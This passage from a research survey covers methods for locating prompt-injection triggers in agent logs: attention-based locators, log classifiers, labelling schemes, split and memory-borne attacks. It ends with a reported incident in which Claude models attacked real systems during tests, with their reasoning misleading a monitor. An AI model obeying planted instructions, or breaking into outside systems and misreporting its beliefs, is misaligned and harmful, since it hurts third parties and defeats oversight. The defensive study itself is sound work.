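5. Finally, AttnLocate looks up who supplied the span and checks whether that source had the authority to direct the action.

Suppose the network is most confident at token 140 of the fourth email and predicts that the span starts 18 tokens earlier and ends 22 tokens later. AttnLocate then returns tokens 122 to 162, which has an IoU of 0.93 with the planted line at tokens 121 to 160.

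The authority check lets an operator change the rules without retraining. When only the system prompt and the user had authority, AttnLocate caught 94.9% of unauthorised actions and wrongly flagged 8.6% of authorised ones. When tools and their results also had some authority, it caught 90.9% and wrongly flagged 4.8%.

Gao and colleagues used two benchmarks. InjecAgent puts malicious instructions in the output of tools, as in the inbox example. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, GPT-4 followed these instructions in roughly a quarter of cases. MCPTox puts the instructions in the descriptions that tell an agent what its tools do, so the agent can read the attack before it calls any tool.

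AttnLocate had a mean IoU of 0.743 across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.69 to 0.86. On average, 88% of its spans reached an IoU of 0.5 and 73% reached 0.7. A typical span therefore marks the right sentence or two, but its boundaries are somewhat wrong. This is accurate enough for a human reader.

Accuracy fell as inputs got longer, which Gao and colleagues attribute to dilution. Mean IoU was 0.81 on inputs of up to 256 tokens and 0.70 on those above 2,048. The share of attacks caught fell from 97% to 86%, while the false-positive rate also fell, from 7.1% to 1.6%. Lowering the alarm threshold for long inputs might therefore recover some of the missed attacks, but it wouldn't make the spans more accurate.

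They normally trained a separate locator for each model and benchmark. To test transfer, they trained one on Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and applied it to other models without retraining. On Phi-4, which is from a different family, its mean IoU was 0.66, compared with 0.86 for a locator trained on Phi-4. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, the transferred locator had a higher IoU than one trained with reasoning off (0.80 against 0.72) but a lower detection AUROC (0.87 against 0.95). The location of high attention may transfer better than the attention level that indicates a problem. All the target models except Phi-4 were Qwen models or derived from them.

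Gao and colleagues also compared AttnLocate with TracLLM, the attribution method that searches groups of texts. With Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, AttnLocate detected 92.7% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, while TracLLM detected 90.0% with a rate of 12.9%. AttnLocate's false-positive rate would be far higher without the correction for attention sinks described earlier. Attribution was much more competitive here than in the PromptLocate tests, probably because this comparison counted only attacks that had guided the agent's action as positives.

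### Several thousand tokens

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured localization on documents and code from LongBench, a benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Its tool needs no training labels. It gives the context to a separate language model with a prompt to follow any instructions in the context, has the model generate a single token, and identifies which parts of the context received the most attention. An injected instruction should stand out because the prompt directs the model's attention to instructions.

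For each token, PISanitizer averages the attention over the heads in each layer and takes the highest average across layers. It smooths these values, merges nearby peaks, and deletes the strongest group of tokens if its peak exceeds 0.01. It repeats the process up to five times, in case there are several injections.

Prompting the model to follow any instruction matters because ordinary questions also direct attention to useful text. When Geng and colleagues used the user's question as the prompt instead, the tool deleted text needed for the answer, and the score on clean question-answering inputs fell from 0.59 to 0.42. With the prompt to follow any instruction, the score stayed at 0.59.

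On contaminated inputs, 80% of the tokens PISanitizer deleted were injected, and it deleted 90% of all injected tokens. On clean inputs, it deleted fewer than one token on average. It took about 1.8 seconds per input. These localization results are the best of the five tools on long inputs, but many of the injected instructions were blunt commands to output a particular answer. The fixed threshold of 0.01 could also become a problem in much longer contexts, where attention spreads over more tokens.

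Geng and colleagues ran PromptLocate on the same inputs. It reduced the success rate of their default attack to between 0% and 5%, but it also deleted a lot of harmless text. On clean inputs for a passage-retrieval task, the model's accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. The underlying detector flagged every clean input as contaminated, so PromptLocate searched for injections that weren't there. When no stretch qualifies, PromptLocate marks everything to the end of the text, which may have added to the damage. The model took more than ten minutes on average to answer with PromptLocate, compared with about ten seconds with PISanitizer.

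PISanitizer has a different weakness. It can't tell a malicious instruction from a legitimate one. On AgentDojo without attacks, it lowered task completion from 82% to 71%. Geng and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 tasks it harmed depended on instructions in the material the agent read, such as a request to pay a bill into a given account. An investigator using the tool would get a list of instructions in the context, including some the agent was supposed to follow.

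### Selecting text and then judging it

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the selected text is malicious. It first uses attention to find the text that most influenced the agent's action. It averages the attention from the action to each context token over all heads and layers, and finds the ten-token window with the highest average. It keeps 150 tokens before this window and 50 after it, because the most attended token may be a full stop that sums up the sentence before it. It then does the same for two more windows, which brings the total to 630 tokens.

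A second language model, the judge, reads these 630 tokens together with the user's task and the agent's action. It applies a written list of rules to decide whether the text contains an injection and, if so, quotes the injection. Under one rule, an instruction needed for the user's task is not an injection. The judge reads about 3% of a 20,000-token context, but it would read about half of the 1,200-token inbox run.

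On LongBench, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from as much as 89% to at most 6%, with almost no effect on the answers to clean inputs. On AgentDojo, it reduced attack success from 22% to at most 1%, while task completion without attacks fell from 73% to 71%.

These results don't show how often the windows contained the injection. When Wang and colleagues gave the judge the whole context, attack success on LongBench was at most 10%, and on most tasks it was within a few points of the full system's. The judge also receives the agent's action, and its prompt describes an action beyond the user's task as a sign of injection, so it could correctly flag an injection even when the windows don't contain the injected text. Wang and colleagues could have measured how well the judge's quotations matched the true injections, but they report only attack success and task performance.

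### Working from the log

DriftNet, by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, reads a finished log and gives each step one of four labels: benign, injection entry point, hijacked, or resisted injection. It doesn't use the agent's attention or require running the agent again.

A frozen text encoder turns each step into a vector. Four more numbers indicate whether the arguments contain email or web addresses, and whether those addresses are outside the user's known contacts and domains. A small transformer then processes all the steps in both directions, so a suspicious transfer at step five can affect how it labels an email at step three. One output classifies the run and another labels the steps, and the training loss is the sum of their losses.

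In 98.7% of 775 attacked runs held out for testing, DriftNet found the exact step where the injection entered. It raised no alarms on 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an injection, but it wrongly flagged six of 204 runs designed to look like attacks.

Injections are relatively easy to find in this benchmark, partly because its runs average only 5.7 steps. In 85% of the attacked test runs, the first hijacked action comes immediately after the injection, so a model that recognises the action can find the injection by going back one step. The other 15% are a better test because harmless steps separate the two, and DriftNet still found where the injection entered in 94.9% of them.

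One language model generated all the runs, and names and companies in the text partly indicate the correct classification. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a lookup using only a run's fictional setting could classify 86.9% of runs correctly. This shortcut can inflate the detection score, but it doesn't identify the step that contains the injection. They also read all 12 attacks that DriftNet missed. In nine, the step labelled as the injection contained no recognisable instruction, so the labels were probably wrong.

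### Comparing the five tools

| Tool | Access to the agent's model | Training labels | Unit located | Longest inputs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLocate | None | Clean and contaminated texts and fragments | Short segments of text | 356 words in its own timing test; LongBench in the test by Geng and colleagues | ROUGE-L of 0.94–0.98 on short texts and 0.81–0.96 on AgentDojo |
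| AttnLocate | Attention weights | Spans that guided the action | One span of tokens | A group above 2,048 tokens | Mean IoU of 0.743 overall, 0.70 in the longest group |
| AgentWatcher | None, if another model supplies the attention | Injected text in 20,000 examples | Three windows of 210 tokens, then a quotation | LongBench, 4,000–20,000 tokens | Attack success of at most 6%; no location score |
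| PISanitizer | None; another model supplies the attention | None | Groups of tokens | LongBench, 4,000–20,000 tokens | Precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.90 for tokens |
| DriftNet | None; reads the log | A label for every step and every run | One step | 11 steps | Exact entry step in 98.7% of attacked runs |

For a single prediction, an overlap F1 of $F$ corresponds to an IoU of $F/(2-F)$, so some of these measures can be roughly converted. AttnLocate's IoU of 0.743 would be an F1 of about 0.85, within the range PromptLocate achieved on AgentDojo. PISanitizer's average F1 of 0.82 would be an IoU of about 0.69, close to AttnLocate's result on its longest inputs. Averages don't convert exactly, and ROUGE-L gives credit for matching words that aren't adjacent. The test cases also differ, because AttnLocate's score covers only successful attacks, while PromptLocate's includes failed ones.

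DriftNet's 98.7% can't be compared with scores for marking the right words, because choosing one of about six steps is much easier. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also report an IoU of 0.979, but it measures how well DriftNet identifies the agent's hijacked steps, so it can't be compared with AttnLocate's IoU for text.

Attack success rates indicate little about how accurately a tool locates an injection, and they are even harder to compare because the undefended rates differ between studies. On InjecAgent, with the same model and type of attack, Geng and colleagues measured an undefended success rate of 37%, while Wang and colleagues measured 28%.

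### What the tools learned from

None of the five tools used multiple-instance learning to locate injections from labels on whole runs. AttnLocate learned from marked spans and DriftNet from marked steps. Both kinds of labels are easy to obtain when researchers insert the attacks themselves. PISanitizer did not learn from labels, although its designers still had to choose thresholds.

PromptLocate with its original detector comes closest to learning localization from labels on whole texts. The detector was trained only to classify entire texts as contaminated or clean, but with group search it reached a ROUGE-L of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for the version also trained on fragments. When the attacker put the injection at a random position, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.92. Labels on whole texts can therefore support fairly accurate localization if a search over parts of the text replaces pooling.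 However, Jia and colleagues chose the segmentation threshold using 556 texts with known injections, and the test texts were short. The original detector flagged every clean input on LongBench, so a search there for the shortest flagged passage could easily end in harmless text.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned AgentWatcher's judge with two kinds of label. The first rewarded the judge for correctly detecting whether an input contained an injection. For inputs with an injection, the second rewarded it according to how closely its quotation matched the injected text. Attack success on LongBench was at most 4% with the first reward and 6% with the second, while task completion on AgentDojo without attacks was 68% and 71%. Labels on whole inputs therefore worked about as well for detection as labels on the injected text. The comparison is weak evidence about localization, because nobody scored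 the quotations and the judge already did nearly as well before any fine-tuning.

DriftNet's benchmark has labels for both runs and steps, so it would allow a direct comparison of training with and without step labels. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained only with both kinds together.

The longest inputs in these tests are also much shorter than the runs that are hardest to review. LongBench inputs reach 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the average length of the failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor*, described earlier. They also consist of documents or code with a single task, without an agent's own reasoning and actions in between. DriftNet's longest runs have only 11 steps.

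## When are trajectory labels enough, and when are finer labels needed?

Trajectory labels can be enough to train a trigger locator if they match what the locator should find and the safe runs contain the same harmless text as the unsafe ones. Records of real incidents often meet neither condition. Marking where a few triggers occur may then help more than adding thousands of outcome labels.

Finer labels come free with a synthetic benchmark, but a real incident usually comes with only an outcome.

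### What the labels cost

Suppose an operator has 10,000 trajectories with 60 tool outputs each. Labelling each trajectory's outcome takes 10,000 labels, which a program can often supply. Labelling every tool output takes 600,000 labels, or 5,000 hours of reading at 30 seconds per output.

Few projects would need all 600,000 labels, though. Under the standard assumption, labeling a run safe marks all 60 of its outputs as negative. If 100 of the 10,000 runs are unsafe, only their 6,000 outputs need finer labels, and reading those takes about 50 hours. When unsafe runs are rare, the main difficulty is therefore judging each one correctly.

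### What the label means

An outcome label ("the agent acted unsafely") and an exposure label ("an injection was present") train a scorer to find different things.

| Label on the run | Can a negative run contain an injection? | Does the standard assumption hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted unsafely | Yes, if the agent resisted it | Only if "positive" means text that triggered the action in that particular run |
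| An injection was present | No | Yes, but the positive text need not have caused anything |

Labelling runs by exposure (whether an attack reached the agent) instead of by outcome (whether the agent acted unsafely) can change many labels. *StepGuard* tests its guard model on 100 recorded runs that its researchers read and labelled by outcome. The set has 25 ordinary runs, 25 in which an attack reached the agent without leading to an unsafe action, and 50 with unsafe actions. Labelling by exposure would have moved at least 25 of the 100 runs to the positive class.

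An investigator who records both labels can choose which runs to compare. If the negative runs contain no injections, a scorer can succeed by recognising injected text, and applying it only to unsafe runs will often find the trigger. If the negative runs contain injections that the agent resisted, the scorer must find what made the agent obey, which is the harder task described earlier.

### How recent projects label steps

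Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, train a monitor that checks each action before the agent executes it. To create step labels, a language model reads each unsafe run to the end and marks three of the agent's actions:

- The signal is the first action that shows intent or preparation for the later violation.
- The boundary is the first action that is itself unsafe.
- The last preventable step is the action that makes the harm irreversible.

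The signal, the boundary and the last preventable step can all be the same action. From the signal until the boundary, the monitor should ask for clarification. From the boundary through the last preventable step, it should stop the agent.

A second model checks each proposed label against the part of the run visible at that step, without seeing the first model's reasoning. Gu and colleagues also checked the last preventable steps against the benchmarks' own trajectory labels. For 12 of 14 monitors, the share of unsafe runs caught in time was within 2.3 percentage points of the share caught at all. If the labels came too early, many correct alarms would have counted as late, so the small gap suggests that the labels were not too early. This check wouldn't detect labels that came too late.

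In the inbox run, the agent's fourth tool call returns the planted line, and its seventh forwards the file. But the labelling instructions allow only agent actions as landmarks, so all three landmarks would fall on the seventh call unless the agent visibly prepared for it earlier. A locator trained on these landmarks would find the forwarding instead of the email that triggered it. In a longer run, the trigger could be dozens of tool outputs before the unsafe action.

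The monitor's verdicts include information closer to a trigger label. Each verdict can include a citation to the earliest previous record that provides enough evidence for it, along with a label for a source of the unsafe pressure, such as external content or the user's request. In the inbox run, the cited record might be the fourth email. But evidence that an action is unsafe isn't always what caused it. For example, a company rule against sharing contracts would be evidence that forwarding one was unsafe, but the rule didn't cause the agent to forward it.

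In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) mark the first hazardous step, the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if executed. They note that most existing benchmarks provide only trajectory labels. For three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 drafted the step labels, two people reviewed them independently, and a further round settled disagreements. The reviewers chose the same step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

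That is far higher than the 40.3% agreement between the students who marked root causes for *LongRCA Bench*. A hazardous action is more concrete than a root cause, and many of the runs are shorter. The draft labels may also have biased the reviewers towards the same answer.

Lin and colleagues used these reviewed labels for testing. They trained on a fourth benchmark, which has its own step labels, and extended each hazard label backwards to teach early warning. If the hazard is at step $t_{\text{haz}}$, each of the three steps before it gets the label

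$$y_t = \exp\left(-\frac{t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1}{1.5}\right),$$

and earlier steps get zero. In the inbox run, opening the sixth email would get a label of 1, opening the fifth 0.51, and opening the fourth 0.26. This may be useful for warning that harm is near, but it would mislead a trigger locator. The harmless sixth email would get the highest label, and a trigger more than three steps before the action would get none.

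*StepGuard* sets the position of the unsafe step in advance, so it doesn't have to search for it. A language model plans a run with exactly one designated unsafe action and simulates it. The pipeline then keeps everything before that action and generates two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and completes the task another way. A separate harmless run uses the same set of tools, so the tools' names don't reveal the label.

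When the risk is an injected instruction, the simulator also tags the planted text with an internal marker. These tags could serve as trigger labels without further annotation, but two features of the data limit its use for training a locator. First, the simulator introduces the planted text at the step with the unsafe action, so a locator might learn to pick the latest tool output. Second, the safe continuations follow the same planted text as the unsafe one. If each bag contains only what the agent had read before the decision, all three bags are identical but their labels differ, so no scorer that sees only the text can fit them. Hidden states might differ, but the safe continuations ran under different system prompts, so a probe could learn to recognise the prompt instead.

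### Why step labels are ambiguous

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent MechSuits* that step labels in malicious trajectories are inherently ambiguous. They study agents that operate a computer through typed commands. Such an agent might create an empty script, make it executable, and later fill it with harmful code. Labelling all three steps harmful treats the task's purpose as a property of each action, which makes the labels less useful for deciding when to intervene. But labelling the first two benign understates their part in the attack.

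They label a step harmful only if it directly carries out an attack or is harmful in itself. Refusals and all steps of benign tasks count as benign. They leave the preparatory steps of malicious tasks out of the probe's training data, but stress that those steps may still carry risk.

Their results also show that labels suited to one purpose, such as steering an agent, may not suit another, such as detecting injections. The probe, trained on labels for harmful commands, classified steps with 95% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, when the user had set the malicious task. It did not fire reliably when the malicious instruction came from the environment, as in the inbox run. Even so, when the researchers steered the agent using directions derived from the probe, attack success fell from 86.7% to 6.7%.

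Gu and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their signal step, because people can disagree about when the evidence becomes sufficient. They therefore measure alarm timing from the last preventable step, which depends on an irreversible action. Trigger labels can be more reliable than signal labels, because reviewers who disagree can remove each candidate trigger and rerun the agent.

### Learning step costs from sets of runs

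*SafeMIL* shows that a model can learn a score for each step without any step labels. It works on simulated robots, with 50 recorded runs known to break a safety limit and 200 unlabelled runs that mix safe and unsafe behaviour. Its bags are sets of whole runs or short pieces of runs. The model assigns each step, consisting of a state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$, a cost $\hat{c}$ between 0 and 1. A bag of $K$ runs then gets the score

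$$\mathrm{Score}(B) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\tau \in B}\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat{c}(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\gamma = 0.99$ gives later steps slightly less weight. Training pushes the scores of bags from the unsafe set above those of bags from the unlabelled set.

The positive instance here is a whole safe run, and an unlabelled bag is positive if it contains at least one safe run. If half of the unlabelled runs are safe, a bag of eight contains at least one safe run 99.6% of the time. When the pieces are short, some bags from the unsafe set also contain harmless behaviour, but averaging over many pieces reduces the effect of these errors. The main experiments used 128 pieces per bag, each five or ten steps long.

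The robots trained with these costs behaved more safely than those trained with four other methods in four of six tasks. The evaluation measured only the robots' behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the costs were highest at the risky steps. The researchers could have checked this, because the original data included the true cost of every step, which they removed before training.

*SafeMIL* needs the kind of data that an agent operator may well have, such as 50 known incidents and thousands of unreviewed logs. But adding up costs suits dangers that build up over many steps, such as driving too fast. It dilutes the signal from a single planted line in a long run, as mean pooling does.

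### What matched pairs add

As described earlier, if a safe run and an unsafe run differ in only one segment, we can rule out everything they share, including any payroll footer, as the trigger. The two outcome labels then give the same information as one location label.

Such pairs are easy to make in a benchmark, but after a real incident the investigator first has to find which segment to change. If a run has 60 tool outputs and a single trigger, the investigator can find it in about six reruns by removing half of the remaining candidates each time. Doing this for 100 unsafe runs takes about 600 reruns, or several times as many if the agent's choices vary between attempts. The investigator also needs to be able to reset the environment.

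If the safe run lacks the planted line, it is always shorter, and a scorer could learn to use length, as a simple classifier did in the web-agent tests described earlier. It would be better to replace the line with a harmless instruction of similar length and style, such as a request to file contract.pdf under "suppliers". The investigator should then let the agent choose its action again, because the pair of runs is useful only if the outcomes differ.

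Recent projects mostly build pairs that share their earlier context and differ only later. Gu and colleagues created 512 unsafe runs with benign twins. Each twin has the same records before the boundary and changes one thing at the boundary, such as a permission, a recipient or the agent's action. *StepGuard* likewise keeps the context before the unsafe action and changes the action. A monitor trained on these pairs learns to judge an action in its context. Pairs for training a trigger locator would instead change what the agent read and then let the agent act.

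Pairs are also useful for testing because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every unsafe run but misclassify the safe run in every pair. Gu and colleagues matched 327 unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task. The untrained model classified both runs correctly in 36.4% of pairs and flagged both in 55.0%. After full training, it classified both correctly in 75.5%.

### What a few located triggers add

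Another option is to keep the trajectory labels and locate the trigger in a few unsafe runs. The training loss could combine both:

$$L = \sum_{\text{all runs}} L_{\text{run}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{located runs}} L_{\text{segments}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the influence of the located triggers.

In the payroll example, suppose one scorer gives 0.99 to the email with the planted line and 0.01 to the other five, while another gives 0.99 to the email with the footer and 0.01 to the rest. Both fit the outcome labels equally well. An investigator then locates the trigger in one unsafe run. With a loss of $-\ln s$ for the trigger and $-\ln(1-s)$ for each other email, that run adds 0.06 to the loss of the correct scorer and 9.25 to that of the footer scorer. One located trigger therefore separates the two scorers, which no number of similar outcome labels would do. However, a large network might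 memorise one run, so training would need located triggers from several different sources.

Some located runs are worth holding back to test the locator. If it misses the trigger in all of ten randomly chosen runs, a true hit rate above about 26% is unlikely (at 95% confidence). Ten runs are enough to detect a locator that always picks the footer, but far too few to compare two good locators. If investigators locate only blatant planted commands, a locator may do well on those but fail on triggers that look harmless.

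Some tests on agents have combined trajectory and step labels, but they measured how well a monitor judges runs, not whether it finds the trigger. In *StepGuard*, adding labels on partial runs raised average accuracy on three whole-run benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%, even though the number of training examples stayed the same.

Gu and colleagues found that adding more step labels can make a monitor worse. Their measure, $J$, is the percentage of unsafe runs caught plus the percentage of safe runs left alone, minus 100. Supervised training on about 2,400 selected steps gave a $J$ of 46.2. Training on all 22,000 annotated steps gave 44.6 when each run was one example and 24.5 when each step was a separate example. With separate examples, the correct output was to let the agent continue in 85% of them. Balancing the classes raised $J$ only to 40.1.

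They also compared ways of rewarding the monitor during reinforcement learning. Comparing different decisions at the same point in a run gave a $J$ of 41.2, compared with 39.6 for rewarding whole runs and 34.8 for ordinary step-by-step rewards. The lead over whole-run rewards is small, but the result suggests that finer feedback helps most when the alternatives share the same context. Matched pairs would apply this principle to triggers.

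## What if no single part is the trigger?

If an attacker splits a command between two emails, neither email is dangerous by itself, so looking for one responsible segment fails. It also fails when pressure on the agent builds up over many turns, when the agent has summarised a planted instruction and lost the original, and when the model would have acted unsafely without any outside instruction. In these cases, a locator that must name one segment will give an incomplete or wrong answer. A locator may need to return a set of segments, a chain of steps, or "no external trigger" instead.

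### Parts that are harmless alone

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies users who spread a harmful request over several turns. For example, two early turns might each ask the agent to store part of a destructive command under an innocent name, and the last turn might ask it to run the parts together. The last request doesn't show what the parts contain, and the earlier requests do no damage on their own. The parts are also in the user's own messages, so a bag containing only outside text would leave them out.

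On 365 such tasks, the attacks succeeded 48% to 66% of the time against three undefended models, and 0% to 8% of the time against the same models with a defence called ReDiR. Before each action, ReDiR appends eight learned vectors to the trajectory and runs the whole sequence through the model with a small add-on. The hidden states at those eight positions combine information from the entire trajectory and steer the model's next output. ReDiR was trained on 55 file-system tasks, and attack success stayed below 7% on eight other kinds of tool.

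ReDiR helped much less on AgentDojo, where the attack is an instruction planted in a tool result. With Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered attack success from 20.7% to 13.1%, while another defence that keeps a running memory of safety-relevant events lowered it to 1.2%. So a method that is good at combining scattered evidence is not always the best at stopping a single planted instruction.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *BraveGuard* that labels should cover an agent's whole run, because a file read or a command can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before and after it. They ran an agent on risky computer tasks, had each run labelled safe or unsafe, and trained guard models on those labels. On runs by an agent based on GPT-5.5, the trained guards classified 82.4% correctly on average, compared with 38.8% for existing guard models.

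That gap overstates the benefit. The reported accuracy and recall imply that about 74% of these runs were unsafe, so a guard that flagged every run would have been right about 74% of the time. They also imply that the trained guards wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe runs. Feng and colleagues didn't train a guard on step labels for the same runs, so the test doesn't show that whole-run labels are better. Their annotations include a rationale that names the commands and dependencies behind each verdict, which is close to a location label, but the guards were trained only on the verdicts.

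An attack may be split across two emails, one naming the file and the other naming the address, so that removing either email stops it. If two emails each contain the whole attack, removing only one does not stop it. The set that a locator should return therefore depends on its purpose. To explain the attack, it should return the smallest set that is enough to produce the action, which is both emails when the attack is split and either email when it is duplicated. To clean the context, it should return the smallest set whose removal prevents the action, which is either email when the attack is split and both when it is duplicated.

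### Learning joint causes from labels on runs

Max pooling can't learn to detect the split command. Suppose some safe runs contain only the email that names the file, which scores $a$, and others contain only the email that names the address, which scores $b$. A run that contains both emails scores $\max(a, b)$, which is no higher than the score of one of the safe runs, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ separates the unsafe runs from all the safe ones.

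Other forms of multiple-instance learning allow for joint causes. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* (2010), illustrate them with a jailer's key chains. Under the presence-based assumption, the door has several different locks, and a useful chain needs a key for each. Under the threshold-based assumption, the door may have several copies of a lock, and opening each copy uses up a key. If $n_c(X)$ is the number of instances of kind $c$ in bag $X$, the bag is positive if and only if

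$$n_c(X) \ge t_c \quad \text{for every required kind } c.$$

If every $t_c$ is 1, the result is the presence-based assumption. If there is also only one required kind, it is the standard assumption. In Foulds and Frank's example, a photograph of a desert has sand, one of an ocean has water and one of a beach has both, but no single patch of the beach photograph shows that it is a beach.

For the inbox, the required kinds might be "names the file" and "names an outside address", and a locator could return one email of each kind. But the labels don't show what the kinds are. One method that Foulds and Frank describe gives every instance its bag's label, grows a decision tree on the instances, and treats each node of the tree as a candidate kind. It then trains a second classifier on the number of instances of each kind in each bag. If the payroll footer appears only in unsafe runs, it could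 easily become one of the kinds.

The collective assumption, that every instance contributes equally to the label, suits gradual build-up better. Mean pooling implements this assumption. A weighted version lets some instances count more, as attention pooling does when it averages scores.

Suppose a run has 20 turns and counts as unsafe if the average score of its turns is above 0.5. Twelve turns push the agent towards the action and score 0.8 each, and the other eight score 0.1, so the average is 0.52. Removing any one of the twelve only lowers the average to 0.505, but removing any two lowers it to 0.489, and the run then counts as safe. There are 66 such pairs, and removing any of them works equally well. A locator that returned one pair would be correct but misleading. Reporting that twelve turns contributed about equally would be more informative.

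Adding up scores can handle the split command too. If each fragment scores 0.6 and the alarm threshold is 1, only the two together trigger the alarm. Each email also keeps its own clear score. But two harmless emails that both name the file would also reach 1.2 and trigger the alarm, because a sum doesn't require the parts to be of different kinds.

Networks that let instances interact can learn that requirement. One approach that Foulds and Frank review links instances that are close together in feature space and classifies the resulting graph. Transformers let every instance draw on all the others. Such interaction can greatly improve detection. For example, attention pooling over features passed Raff and Holt's test with two required kinds of instance, while max pooling failed it. However, each instance's score then depends on the other instances, which can be a serious drawback, as TransMIL's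 poor instance scores on the digit bags show. The eight vectors in ReDiR have the same drawback, since each summarizes the whole trajectory.

A compromise is to score pairs of segments as well as single ones, since an investigator can still read a high-scoring pair. Six emails make 15 pairs and sixty tool outputs make 1,770, which is manageable. But sixty outputs make 34,220 triples, so the approach soon becomes impractical as commands are split into more pieces.

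### A trigger that has left the context

Agents often write summaries to memory, and the context for later steps may contain only the summary. If the agent notes "contract.pdf is to go to the outside address" and then drops the six emails from its context, a search of the remaining text can find the note but not the email that prompted it.

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tracked planted text through this process in a benchmark of 950 runs with five models. Each planted instruction contained a unique code, and a logger recorded whether the code reached the agent, the memory, a second agent that read the memory, and an outgoing action. In the two-agent test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary, and the second worked from that summary. The code reached the outgoing action in all eight runs with GPT-4o-mini, all eight with DeepSeek Chat, three of 20 with GPT-5-mini,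 and none of 40 with two Claude models. In every run where the code did not reach the outgoing action, it was already missing from the summary.

In the successful attacks, the web page was never in the second agent's context. Deleting parts of that context could at best identify the memory record, which the first agent wrote. The investigator needs to trace the attack from the page through the summary to the action.

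Whether an attack works can depend on which model passes it along. When one copy of GPT-4o-mini summarised a poisoned PDF for another, the code reached the second copy in all three runs but never appeared in an outgoing action. When DeepSeek wrote the summary, GPT-4o-mini acted on it in all three runs. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it, but three runs per condition are too few to confirm this.

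Wang traced the chain by matching words in each outgoing action against earlier tool results and memory. This identified the correct path in all 22 compromised runs it was applied to. Matching was easy because the planted instructions were blunt and carried unique codes. A summary in different words would leave less to match. Shared words also show where material came from without proving that it caused the action. In one attack, the legitimate report and the malicious one traced back to the same memory record.

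*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) proposes a system that returns a chain directly. The system builds a graph of how information flowed through a run, then reports where the injection entered and the path from there to the harmful action. In the paper's example, a hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent through several ordinary-looking steps before it sends an access token to an outside address. Most links in this chain are the agent's own actions, which a list of suspicious documents would leave out.

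A chain is the right output whenever the outside text leads to the unsafe action through the agent's notes or another agent's message. An investigator can test the links separately by giving the second agent a clean summary, then removing the planted text and having the first agent write a new summary. Both tests require a log of what the agent read, including text it later dropped.

### Build-up in a real case

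In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Nobody had planted an instruction to attack outsiders.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model then used to enter a real company's database.

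The tool outputs contained evidence that these systems were real. When researchers showed each output by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. The outputs were the same in both tests, and only what the model had already read, concluded and done was different, so no single output can explain the gap.

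The model's reasoning also misled a monitor. Mythos 5 repeatedly called the environment a simulation in its reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the monitor could read that reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed it. A locator that reads the agent's account of a run could be misled in the same way.

Researchers also paused the run at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250, fell to nearly zero after the system first summarised the context to save space, then rose to about 40% after a second summary. The model's stated view therefore changed with its accumulated context, including how a summary condensed it.

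Anthropic tested whether the model kept going mainly because it had already started. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then replayed the run from points near harmful actions. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context. It stopped 55% of the time when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. The researchers found the same pattern in the other two incidents they studied in depth.

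For a run like this, a locator should return a stretch of the trajectory, starting where the agent committed to its plan. This stretch should include the agent's own steps, which a search for planted instructions would leave out.

### When the model needs no outside instruction

The false statement that there was no internet access looks like an obvious trigger. Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described them as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

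Researchers showed why by adding text to transcripts from Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and replaying them. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

| Model | Text added before the replay | Replays in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that it was real | 0% |
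| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

(For Mythos 5, the figures cover its original plan. In 22% of the replays with the outright statement, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.)

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often. So a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation, although a plain correction did stop the original plan.

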